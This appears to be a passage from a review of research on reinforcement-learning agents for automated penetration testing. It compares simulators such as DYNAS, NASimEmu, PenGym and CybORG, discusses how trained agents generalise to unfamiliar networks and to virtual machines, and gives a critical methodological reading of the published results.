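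*DYNAS* is aimed more directly at attack research. It adds four difficulties to NASimEmu, a descendant of NASim. The table gives their hardest settings and the paper's assessment of six earlier systems: NASim, NASimEmu, PenGym, IAPTF, DynPen and WCE, a proposed framework for continuous testing.

| Difficulty | Hardest setting in *DYNAS* | Support in the six earlier systems |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection, which can isolate a host, repair it or watch it more closely | Reacts when a host's detection level passes a threshold between 0.65 and 0.88 | Limited in IAPTF, none in the others |
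| Wrong scan results | 1.5% to 7%, depending on the scan | None |
| Services that go down and later return | 1% | Limited in DynPen, none in the others |
| Actions that time out | 1.5% | None |

Even a small chance of a timeout adds up over a long attack. If each action has an independent 1.5% chance of timing out, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 78% chance of at least one timeout.

The comparison somewhat favours *DYNAS*, because the researchers chose features that they had added. "None" in the table means only that the publications they cite don't document the feature. The table omits CyberBattleSim and CybORG, although the researchers discuss both elsewhere and acknowledge that CyberBattleSim has a defender. It is still good evidence that NASim and its best-known descendants leave out all four difficulties.

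### Training with and without defences

The main experiment in *DYNAS* compared the researchers' own hierarchical agent, Pen-DHRL, with three simpler agents that choose each action directly. It used simulated networks of roughly 80 to 90 hosts in four scenarios. In one condition, all four difficulties were active from the start of training. In the other, the first 30% of training had no difficulties, the next 30% had mild ones, and the last 40% had the hardest settings. The agents then faced the difficulties in the tests. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest average among the four scenarios.

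| Agent | Return, defences from the start | Return, staged training | Hosts captured, defences from the start | Hosts captured, staged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | −41 to −28 | 88 to 254 | 0 to 1 | 14 to 28 |
| Invariant | −560 to −458 | 98 to 263 | 0 to 2 | 15 to 30 |
| Attention | −523 to −224 | 48 to 253 | 0 to 1 | 9 to 27 |
| Pen-DHRL | 31 to 217 | 83 to 249 | 9 to 30 | 15 to 30 |

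With defences active from the start of training, the three simpler agents had negative returns in all four scenarios and captured almost nothing. With staged training, every return was positive, and agents of the same design later captured many hosts under the same conditions. The defences therefore stopped the simpler agents from learning, but didn't make the networks impossible to attack.

The researchers explain that an untrained agent collects heavy penalties before it reaches any valuable host, and so learns to end the attack early instead of exploring. The first half of this explanation is plausible, but their own figures contradict the second. The three simpler agents achieved nothing, yet they averaged between 387 and 400 steps per attack, with a limit of 400.

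Another experiment is more relevant to earlier research because its agents trained without intrusion detection and were then tested with it. The next table compares the average number of hosts these agents captured with the results of staged training. The VarA scenario has less reliable exploits and higher action costs than the reference scenario.

| Agent | Reference scenario, trained without detection | Reference scenario, staged training | VarA, trained without detection | VarA, staged training |
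|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 30.6 | 28.5 | 10.5 | 18.5 |
| Invariant | 30.9 | 29.8 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| Attention | 26.9 | 27.4 | 0.3 | 17.3 |
| Pen-DHRL | 27.8 | 30.4 | 16.5 | 19.6 |

In the reference scenario, undefended training did little harm to the number of captures, though GNN and Invariant needed about 350 steps, compared with 117 and 139 after staged training. In VarA it did much more harm, and Attention captured almost nothing. Yet with defences off throughout, Attention had captured about 35 hosts in VarA and GNN about 37. A client who chose between them on that basis would have seen no important difference. (Other settings may have changed between these experiments, because the returns are on very different scales.)

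Results from undefended simulators are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would perform against defences, or even of which agent would perform better. They are still valid for the easier, undefended task. In tests, language-model attackers also succeeded much less often on ranges with defenders.

*DYNAS* switches on all four difficulties together, so readers cannot tell which of them caused the failures. The agent receives a penalty each time the intrusion detection responds, so the size of the negative returns depends partly on the penalty the designers chose, although the low captures do not. The tables give one figure per combination, with no range across repeated training runs.

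Most importantly, *DYNAS* is itself a simulator. Its scan errors and timeouts are settings, not measurements from a company's network. Its defence reacts according to rules and doesn't plan, and the researchers leave active defenders to future work. They chose simulation because it let them run many repeatable attempts with few resources and control each difficulty separately. Their experiments show that adding defences can change the results a great deal, but not how large the change would be on a real network.

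### How common the problems are

*SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley et al., 2026) examined methodological problems across the wider field. It covered 66 papers, chosen from 1,603, that were published between 2018 and 2025 and either appeared in leading venues or were cited often. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls and agreed on 81.5% of their initial judgements. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8.

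That average counts partial and complete problems equally. Counting only the complete ones gives 196, or about 3 per paper. Several of the pitfalls concern reporting, such as missing training settings or too few repeated runs. The five in the table are the most relevant to simulators.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers with the full problem | Papers with part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment complexity | Training and testing use an oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 |
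| Non-stationarity | The study ignores changes in the task, such as an opponent who adapts | 23 | 13 |
| Partial observability | The study treats hidden information as if the agent could see it | 20 | 20 |
| Underlying assumptions | The method needs something that real use can't provide | 10 | 9 |
| Gain attribution | The learned policy gets credit for advantages built into the environment | 15 | 18 |

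More than half of the 66 papers did not fully account for change, most often because they assumed that other people in the environment behave in a fixed way. However, 39 of the papers had sufficiently realistic environments.

These figures are weak evidence about penetration testing, because only six of the papers concern it, including those by Hu and colleagues and by Maeda and Mimura. McFadden and colleagues don't publish results for individual papers, because they want to criticise habits rather than people, so anywhere from none to all of the six might have oversimplified environments.

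The three case studies by McFadden and colleagues cover network defence, malware that evades a detector, and the search for flaws in web applications. None involves penetration testing, though the last is the closest. In that study, one group of agents trained only on applications that accept any input, and another trained on a mixture that included applications that filter it. Both groups found about 89% of the flaws in unfiltered applications. In filtered applications, the group with mixed training found 41% and the other group 30%. Scores on unfiltered applications therefore did not predict which group would do better on filtered ones. The uncertainty ranges for filtered applications overlap slightly, but both groups clearly did much worse there.

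In the network defence study's simulator, the attacker and defender take turns, and the defender's best possible score is 0. The apparently minor choice of who moves first greatly affected the results. Defenders trained to move first averaged −17 when they moved first in the test and −73 when the attacker did. Changing the attacker had a similar effect. Defenders trained against an attacker that heads straight for the critical server scored −19 against it, but −104 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. An attacking agent trained against a single defender, or none, could be just as brittle, but this experiment didn't test one.

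### Advice from builders of defensive simulators

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which collects advice from a workshop of 25 specialists, divides the difference between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and opponents and their real counterparts. The modelling gap arises from how designers turn the simulated network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A simulator could therefore copy real machines perfectly and still teach an agent the wrong task.

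Their advice supports part of Simon and colleagues' defence. They recommend starting with a small problem that keeps the essential decisions and causes, then adding realism step by step. On this view, a simulator without defenders can be a sensible first step, provided the researchers later add realism and check that the simple version preserved the problem's structure.

Hicks and colleagues write for people who train defenders and mention attacking agents only briefly, so their advice does not all apply equally well to penetration testing.

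Real actions take different amounts of time and can overlap, whereas most simulators give each action one step and make the participants take turns. In Schwartz's timings on virtual machines, one exploit took as long as 12 to 20 scans. A simulator that counts each as one step, and discounts rewards by the step, distorts their relative durations for both attackers and defenders.

Simulated users also matter for training both attacking and defending agents. Hicks and colleagues warn that without them, a defender may learn to protect a network by disrupting everyone's work. A penetration tester also has to avoid harming the client's business, but a simulated network without users has no business activity for an agent to disrupt.

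The advice on observations needs more adaptation. Hicks and colleagues object to "magic" observations, which give an agent facts that no real monitoring tool could supply, but what counts as magic depends on the agent's role. An attacker has to discover what a host runs, which a defender can usually look up. In *DYNAS*, the attacking agent sees each host's detection level and the threshold for an alert. The paper argues that authorised tests often grant this kind of access. That may be true of a test run jointly with the client's security team, but in a black-box test these observations would be magic.

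Hicks and colleagues also advise designers to block invalid actions so that agents don't waste training time on them. This could even be harmful if applied to attackers without thought. Although blocking usually reveals nothing new to a defender, it can reveal a host's configuration to an attacker, as it apparently does in the training that Simon and colleagues used.

The advice on rewards transfers least well to penetration testing. Hicks and colleagues prefer a few rewards tied closely to the real goal, and explain that this works for defenders because they start with an uncompromised network and want to keep it that way. A penetration tester, however, starts outside the network and may need dozens of steps to reach the goal.

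Hicks and colleagues also recommend comparing a simple simulator with realistic machines to see whether actions have the same effects in both. This advice applies equally to attack and defence. They are wary of custom simulators of medium realism, which may add unnecessary complexity and still fail to match a real network. *DYNAS* runs that risk, because its extra difficulties make the task harder for agents whether or not they resemble those of a real test.

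## Whether trained agents work on unfamiliar networks and real machines

A simulator's omissions matter less if agents trained in it also succeed elsewhere. Researchers have tested this in two ways, and an agent can easily pass one test and fail the other. Some researchers put a trained agent on new networks in the same simulator to see whether it has learned more than the layout of one network. Others connect the agent to real or virtual machines to see whether its simulated actions resemble real ones.

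Many published agents have been tested on neither unfamiliar networks nor real machines. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023), in *NASimEmu*, object that researchers commonly train and test an agent on the same unchanging network and count the training steps it needs to find the best attack. A hired tester, by contrast, starts work on a network they have never seen.

The usual measure of what an agent loses in the move is the generalisation gap, its average return on the training networks minus its average return on new ones:

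gap = E_train[G] − E_test[G]

An agent that averages 900 points on familiar networks and 300 on new ones has a gap of 600. A small gap alone doesn't mean an agent performs well, because an agent that scores badly on both kinds of network also has a small gap.

### Remembering what the scans found

For their 2025 study, Simon, Libin and Mees built StochNASim, a version of NASim that generates a new network for every episode. Each network has five to eight hosts, with new operating systems, services and processes. The agent must gain full administrator rights on two sensitive hosts. Because the network changes, it can't rely on a memorised route and has to remember its scan results long enough to use them.

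The researchers compared five versions of PPO that differ in how they handle memory:

- Ordinary PPO has no special means of remembering anything.
- Frame stacking shows the agent its last few observations side by side.
- Observation augmentation adds a running record of earlier results to each new observation.
- An LSTM is a neural network with an internal memory that learns what to keep.
- TrXL uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to look back over earlier steps.

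The running record worked best, although it is much simpler than an LSTM or a transformer. Agents with it learned up to four times faster than the others. The researchers tuned every version, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

The result makes sense because a plain list of facts loses little when the network never changes during an attack. If facts could go out of date, the agent would also need to know how old each one was, and a more flexible memory might be worth the extra complexity. Even without such changes, Simon and colleagues raised solve rates in nearly every setting in NASimJax by keeping the list and adding an LSTM.

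### Handling networks of any size

An agent's neural network can also be poorly suited to unfamiliar computer networks. Janisch and colleagues compared two designs. The conventional one takes a table with 30 rows, one per host, and learns separate weights for each row, so learning that a host in row 2 is worth attacking doesn't help it recognize an identical host in row 9.

The alternative applies the same function f to every host's features xᵢ, then combines the results across all hosts:

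hᵢ = f(xᵢ)

g = [mean of all hᵢ, maximum of all hᵢ]

The agent scores each action on a host using information about that host and a summary of the whole network. The design works with any number of hosts, and what it learns about one host applies to all the others. It has 4,684 trainable parameters, compared with 77,294 for the conventional design.

Janisch and colleagues trained both designs on networks with one or two internal subnetworks and tested them on networks with three. In one experiment they trained on small subnetworks and tested on medium ones, and in the other they did the reverse. The two designs performed about equally well on the training networks, but the size-independent one did better on the new networks in both experiments.

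These attacks were easy in some respects, since the researchers cut off each episode after 20 steps. But unlike NASimJax, they did not guarantee that an attack path existed. One type of training network contained no sensitive host, so the best policy was to stop immediately. Neither design learned to recognise this, and the researchers leave deciding when to stop to later work.

According to Simon and colleagues, Terranova and colleagues (2025) also used a size-independent design, in C-CyberBattleSim, the simulator based on real vulnerability databases. The vulnerabilities it simulates resemble those on real hosts more closely than NASim's generic services do, but the attacks are still simulated. In 2024, Terranova's group found that standard algorithms struggle when much of the network is hidden, and added a record of past events to the agent's observations, much as Simon, Libin and Mees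 did.

### Training on sparse and dense networks

Researchers can also choose the training networks more carefully. Simon and colleagues first tested two standard algorithms, PPO and PQN, in NASimJax on new networks from the same generator, with the same settings as in training. PQN is a form of Q-learning that runs many simulations in parallel. By the end of training, the two algorithms solved similar shares of the networks with 16 and 26 hosts. On 40 hosts, after a billion training steps, PQN solved about 37% and PPO about 15%. The researchers say that neither amounts to a meaningful policy.

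This training would take too long to repeat on real machines. A billion steps would take almost eight years at the four scans per second that Schwartz measured between two virtual machines.

The solve rate is a harsh measure, because an agent that captures all but one of the sensitive hosts gets no credit for the network. Each of the 40 hosts has a 15% chance of being sensitive, so a network has six sensitive hosts on average, or fewer if some are out of reach. If an agent had the same independent chance of capturing each of six hosts, a solve rate of 37% would correspond to about 85% per host, and 15% to about 73%. These agents may therefore have learned a good deal about capturing individual hosts, even though they usually fail to capture every sensitive host in a network.

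The main experiment varied topology density, the probability of a connection between two subnetworks. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 for the 26-host networks, which have an Internet subnetwork, a public zone and eight internal subnetworks. If the generator draws each connection independently, the public zone connects directly to an average of 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 internal subnetworks at the lowest density and 8 × 0.20 = 1.6 at the highest. Denser networks have more routes, but attacks on them tend to be longer because more hosts are within reach, including sensitive ones that the agent must capture.

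Simon and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the training networks. The simplest, domain randomisation, draws a new random network for every episode. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) also saves networks on which the agent still has much to learn and returns to them. Robust PLR updates the policy only on those saved networks. ACCEL creates new networks by making small changes to saved ones, such as adding a service or opening a connection.

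For each network size, the researchers trained policies at three densities and tested each policy at five, using 50 networks per density. On 16-host networks, neither the method nor the training density made a meaningful difference. On 26-host and 40-host networks, training at the lowest density gave the best results at every test density, even on networks much denser than those used in training.

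Training at the highest density harmed every method, but domain randomisation most. On 26 hosts, policies trained with domain randomisation at that density solved an average of about 29% of test networks with ordinary PPO and 19% with an LSTM. The table gives the averages for LSTM policies trained at the highest density.

| Way of choosing training networks | Solve rate, 26 hosts | Solve rate, 40 hosts |
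|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 19% | Not given |
| PLR | Over 90% | 72% |
| Robust PLR | Over 90% | 55% |
| ACCEL | Over 90% | 31% |

Simon and colleagues attribute these results to the order in which agents meet easy and hard tasks. A sparse generator produces many short attacks, so the agent earns rewards early and builds up to longer ones. A dense generator offers few easy networks, and domain randomisation keeps drawing hard ones regardless of what the agent can do. PLR creates a sequence of suitable tasks by repeating networks that are useful at the agent's current level. ACCEL can extend such a sequence, but small changes to very hard networks don't make them easy, which would explain its poor result on 40 hosts.

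This explanation is plausible, and the staged training in *DYNAS* supports it, since most of its agents learned to attack defended networks only after practising on undefended ones. But Simon and colleagues didn't test it separately, for example by keeping the networks dense and varying only the length of the attack. The results in the table also show that agents can learn to do better on 40 hosts than the baseline figures of 37% and 15%, although the two experiments used different test networks.

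The larger limitation is that the experiment varied only connectivity. Within each network size, the number of hosts, the share of vulnerable software and the share of sensitive hosts stayed the same, and Simon and colleagues restrict their conclusions accordingly. The agents' actions also covered only three services and three processes. If the accounting firm installed a fourth vulnerable service, these agents would have no action for it, even if they coped well with new connections.

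Training apparently blocks exploits based on a host's true configuration. This may cause another problem on a client's network, where nobody could supply that information in advance and the agent would face choices it never had to make in training. Simon and colleagues treat transfer to real networks or virtual machines as a separate question that they can't answer with NASimJax alone.

### The same weakness on a different host

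In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou and colleagues describe a test that combines unfamiliar configurations with virtual machines, but on one host at a time. They took 20 vulnerable systems and made three altered copies of each, keeping the weakness the same but changing details such as open ports, the operating system's version and the appearance of the web server.

In this method, the agent first trains on a virtual machine while a program records the scan results. GLM-4, a large language model, then writes plausible variations of those results, and human experts check them. The variations serve as simulated training hosts. A separate language model turns the text of each scan into numbers, so the agent can use the output of real scanning tools.

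Training on the variations uses meta-learning, which looks for a starting policy that adapts quickly. For each host i, the method takes the current policy settings θ and makes one training update:

φᵢ = θ + α∇Jᵢ(θ)

Jᵢ is the expected return on host i, and α sets the size of the update. The method then adjusts θ to raise the total return of the updated policies, Σ Jᵢ(φᵢ). This favors settings that are a good starting point for learning, even if they aren't the best for any one host.

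The researchers compared the result with ordinary PPO and with April, an earlier system by several of the same people. All the agents did well on the hosts they had trained on. The table shows how they performed on the altered copies without further training.

| Training | Altered hosts compromised | Generalisation gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| April | 14% | 990 |
| Ordinary PPO | 44% | 624 |
| New method, 3 variations | 83% | 172 |
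| New method, 5 variations | 92% | 52 |
| New method, 8 variations | 91% | 61 |

The improvement is large, and five variations were enough. But each agent trained for a single weakness, and its altered hosts all had that weakness, so an agent could in principle succeed on all of them by always choosing the same exploit and ignoring the scans. The test shows that irrelevant changes didn't mislead the new agents, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they could find the weakness in an unknown host.

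Another experiment changed the weakness and let the agents keep training. Learning from scratch took 4,045 seconds on average, starting from April's policy took 3,129, and starting from the new method's policy took 2,429. Earlier training saved time, but the agents still needed new training. The experiments don't separate the effect of the variations from that of meta-learning.

Random variation worked well here but failed on dense networks in NASimJax. These results don't conflict, because changing one host keeps the attack about as short as before, while most randomly sampled dense networks require a long attack.

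Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test hosts were somewhat idealised. They chose vulnerabilities they could exploit reliably, most of which let an attacker run commands remotely, and they included no decoys. An attack on a single host also involves no lateral movement.

### One interface for simulated and virtual machines

An emulator is a test network of real or virtual machines on which the agent actually carries out its actions. NASimEmu pairs an emulator with a modified NASim and gives both the same interface, so an agent can run in either without changes.

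The agent chooses only an action and a target, such as scanning the services on a particular host. In the simulator, a program looks up the result. In the emulator, a translation program turns the choice into an instruction for a standard testing tool, runs the tool on an attacking machine and converts its log into the same kind of observation that the simulator would have produced. The translation program also works out how to reach the target through machines that the agent already controls.

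Janisch and colleagues trained an agent in the simulator and followed one of its attacks on an emulated network of ten virtual machines, including the attacker's machine and a router. The agent scanned the machine in the public zone, broke into it and used it to find four more hosts. It broke into one of them and found nothing valuable. Then it picked a host in a different subnetwork, gained access, escalated its privileges and read the protected file. The attack took 17 steps, not counting a few pointless scans that the researchers left out of the log.

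Outside the simulator, network connections and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason. The agent recovered by trying again. It had no memory, and a failed action didn't change its observation, so it tended to choose the same action again. Retrying worked here, but it could waste many steps on an exploit that would never work.

The simulator also makes simplifications that this attack didn't test. An exploit always works if the right service is present, although real software may be patched or configured unusually. The firewall allows either all traffic between two subnetworks or none. The simulator can't store and reuse passwords, so the agent could not have moved through the accounting firm as the human testers did.

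The one successful attack shows that the translation works from start to finish, but it is weak support for Janisch and colleagues' conclusion that the experiment verifies the simulator's realism. It is also little evidence of how the agent would handle unfamiliar layouts. According to the main text, the emulated network came from one of the two scenarios used in training, and the researchers suggest that the agent recognised a subnetwork that rarely holds anything valuable. (The log's introduction names a different scenario, but the command in the log matches the main text.) The agent could also use a clue present in every scenario, because a database program runs on all sensitive hosts but only some of the others.

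*PenGym* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead lets agents train directly on virtual machines. It keeps NASim's scenario files and interface but replaces all six types of simulated action with real ones. The experiments used NASim's smallest standard scenario, "tiny", which has three hosts. Agents trained in PenGym reached the goal in 7.72 steps on average, compared with 11.95 for agents trained in the simulator. PenGym was at least good enough to train on, but a difference of about four steps on such a small network doesn't show how much realism would matter on a large one.

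The agent also didn't always act on the machines during training, because PenGym saves time by storing the result of each successful action and reusing it whenever the agent repeats that action. An exploit that works once therefore works every time for the rest of training. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect realism, because a human tester wouldn't repeat a successful action either. That is true within one attack, but training consists of many attacks, and the exploit should be able to fail in each new one. As training continues, stored results gradually replace the machines' responses, which removes some of the unreliability that Janisch and colleagues had observed.

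Some differences between simulation and reality remain in PenGym. For example, a real operating system scan returns a list of possible systems, whereas a scan in NASim names the right one. According to AlphaGalileo's *Towards a Safe Society 5.0*, a press release about the developers' later, longer journal article, they made the code public, so other groups can test their own agents on it. According to NASimJax, experiments in PenGym and NASimEmu have used networks of up to 16 hosts.

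### What became of CybORG's emulator

The original design of CybORG, the simulator that Tran and colleagues used for their hierarchy of agents, also includes an emulator. Later papers give conflicting accounts of the emulator, and it would not be quite right to conclude from them either that nobody ever finished it or that anyone can download it.

*CybORG* (Baillie, Standen and colleagues, 2020) describes an emulator that builds networks of virtual machines on a commercial cloud service. The paper reports that simple attack exercises already ran on the emulator, but calls its attack and defence functions "nascent". A second paper called *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on the emulator, but still describes the whole system as work in progress.

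The network in these experiments had three machines, one of them the attacker's. The agent had to break into a gateway and go through it to gain full control of an internal server, which took at least seven steps. All 21 agents learned to do this in the simulator. The researchers then ran each agent ten times on the emulator, and 139 of the 210 runs succeeded (66%).

Success rates varied widely between agents. Almost half succeeded every time, while four never did. Without those four, the success rate was 139 out of 170, or 82%. Standen and colleagues attribute some failures to the ordinary unreliability of penetration testing, but they take the agents that always failed as a sign of flaws in the simulator. One agent never took the step that would have routed its attack around the firewall, probably because it had learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's observations that was missing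 from the emulator's.

Some runs may have failed simply because the agent had trained too little. Training stopped as soon as an agent reached the goal within ten steps, which could have been luck. The paper gives no success rate for repeated runs in the simulator, so it is unclear how reliable the agents were before they left it. Still, 210 runs are far better evidence than the single attack in NASimEmu.

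CybORG's emulator was never released to the public. *Automated Cyber Defence*, a 2023 review, describes it as closed source. Janisch and colleagues report that the developers never published it and confirmed by email that they had stopped working on it. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) gives the same account and adds that the public version of CybORG contains only the simulator. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) still describes CybORG as combining simulation with real virtual machines, which was true of the system in 2021 but not of the version other researchers can use.

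Other groups have also paired emulated networks with simulators. *CyGIL* (2021) presents an emulated network in which agents use professional attack tools, and *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) adds a simulator that mirrors that network.

### Phases in the transfer tests

The table lists the phases that each test covered. "Scanning" means all probing of hosts and networks, whether researchers call it reconnaissance or discovery.

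| Test | Targets | Phases exercised |
|---|---|---|
| StochNASim | 5 to 8 simulated hosts | Scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement |
| NASimJax | 16 to 40 simulated hosts | Scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement |
| *Mind the Gap* | One virtual host at a time | Scanning, exploitation |
| NASimEmu's emulator | Eight virtual machines | Scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement, reading a protected file |
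| PenGym | Three virtual machines | Scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement |
| CybORG's emulator | Two virtual machines | Scanning, exploitation, lateral movement |

The tests on virtual machines are evidence that agents can carry out the simulated phases outside a simulator, at least on small networks. These tests cover part of post-exploitation, as do the small tests of privilege escalation and lateral movement that Kujanpää, Maeda and others ran on real machines. None of the tests in the table involved persistence, clean-up or information from public sources. The agent in NASimEmu read a file but didn't have to get it out of the network.

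Even when agents succeed in these tests, the objection that an agent learns only what its environment allows still applies. With a shared interface, the agent has the same list of actions on virtual machines as in the simulator, so moving it to more realistic machines can't add an attack phase. The move can even make an action useless. NASimEmu's simulator has a scan for processes, for example, but the scan does nothing in the emulator because the developers had not yet implemented any processes there.

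The CybORG agent that ignored the firewall had learned a policy in its simulator that could not work on the emulated network. Standen and colleagues wanted an emulator partly to expose such mistakes, so that they could correct the simulator and train again. These corrections make the phases already in the simulator more realistic, but testing on an emulator can't show how an agent would handle a phase for which it has no actions.

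Adding a phase means building both its actions and its observations by hand. To add a new exploit to NASimEmu, a developer must define it in the scenario, connect it to a testing tool and write a program that turns the tool's output into an observation. The developer would have to do the same for every method of persistence or clean-up, and also decide how to reward it. Becker and colleagues conclude that existing specialised agents cannot carry out a complete penetration test because their environments and action lists are too small.
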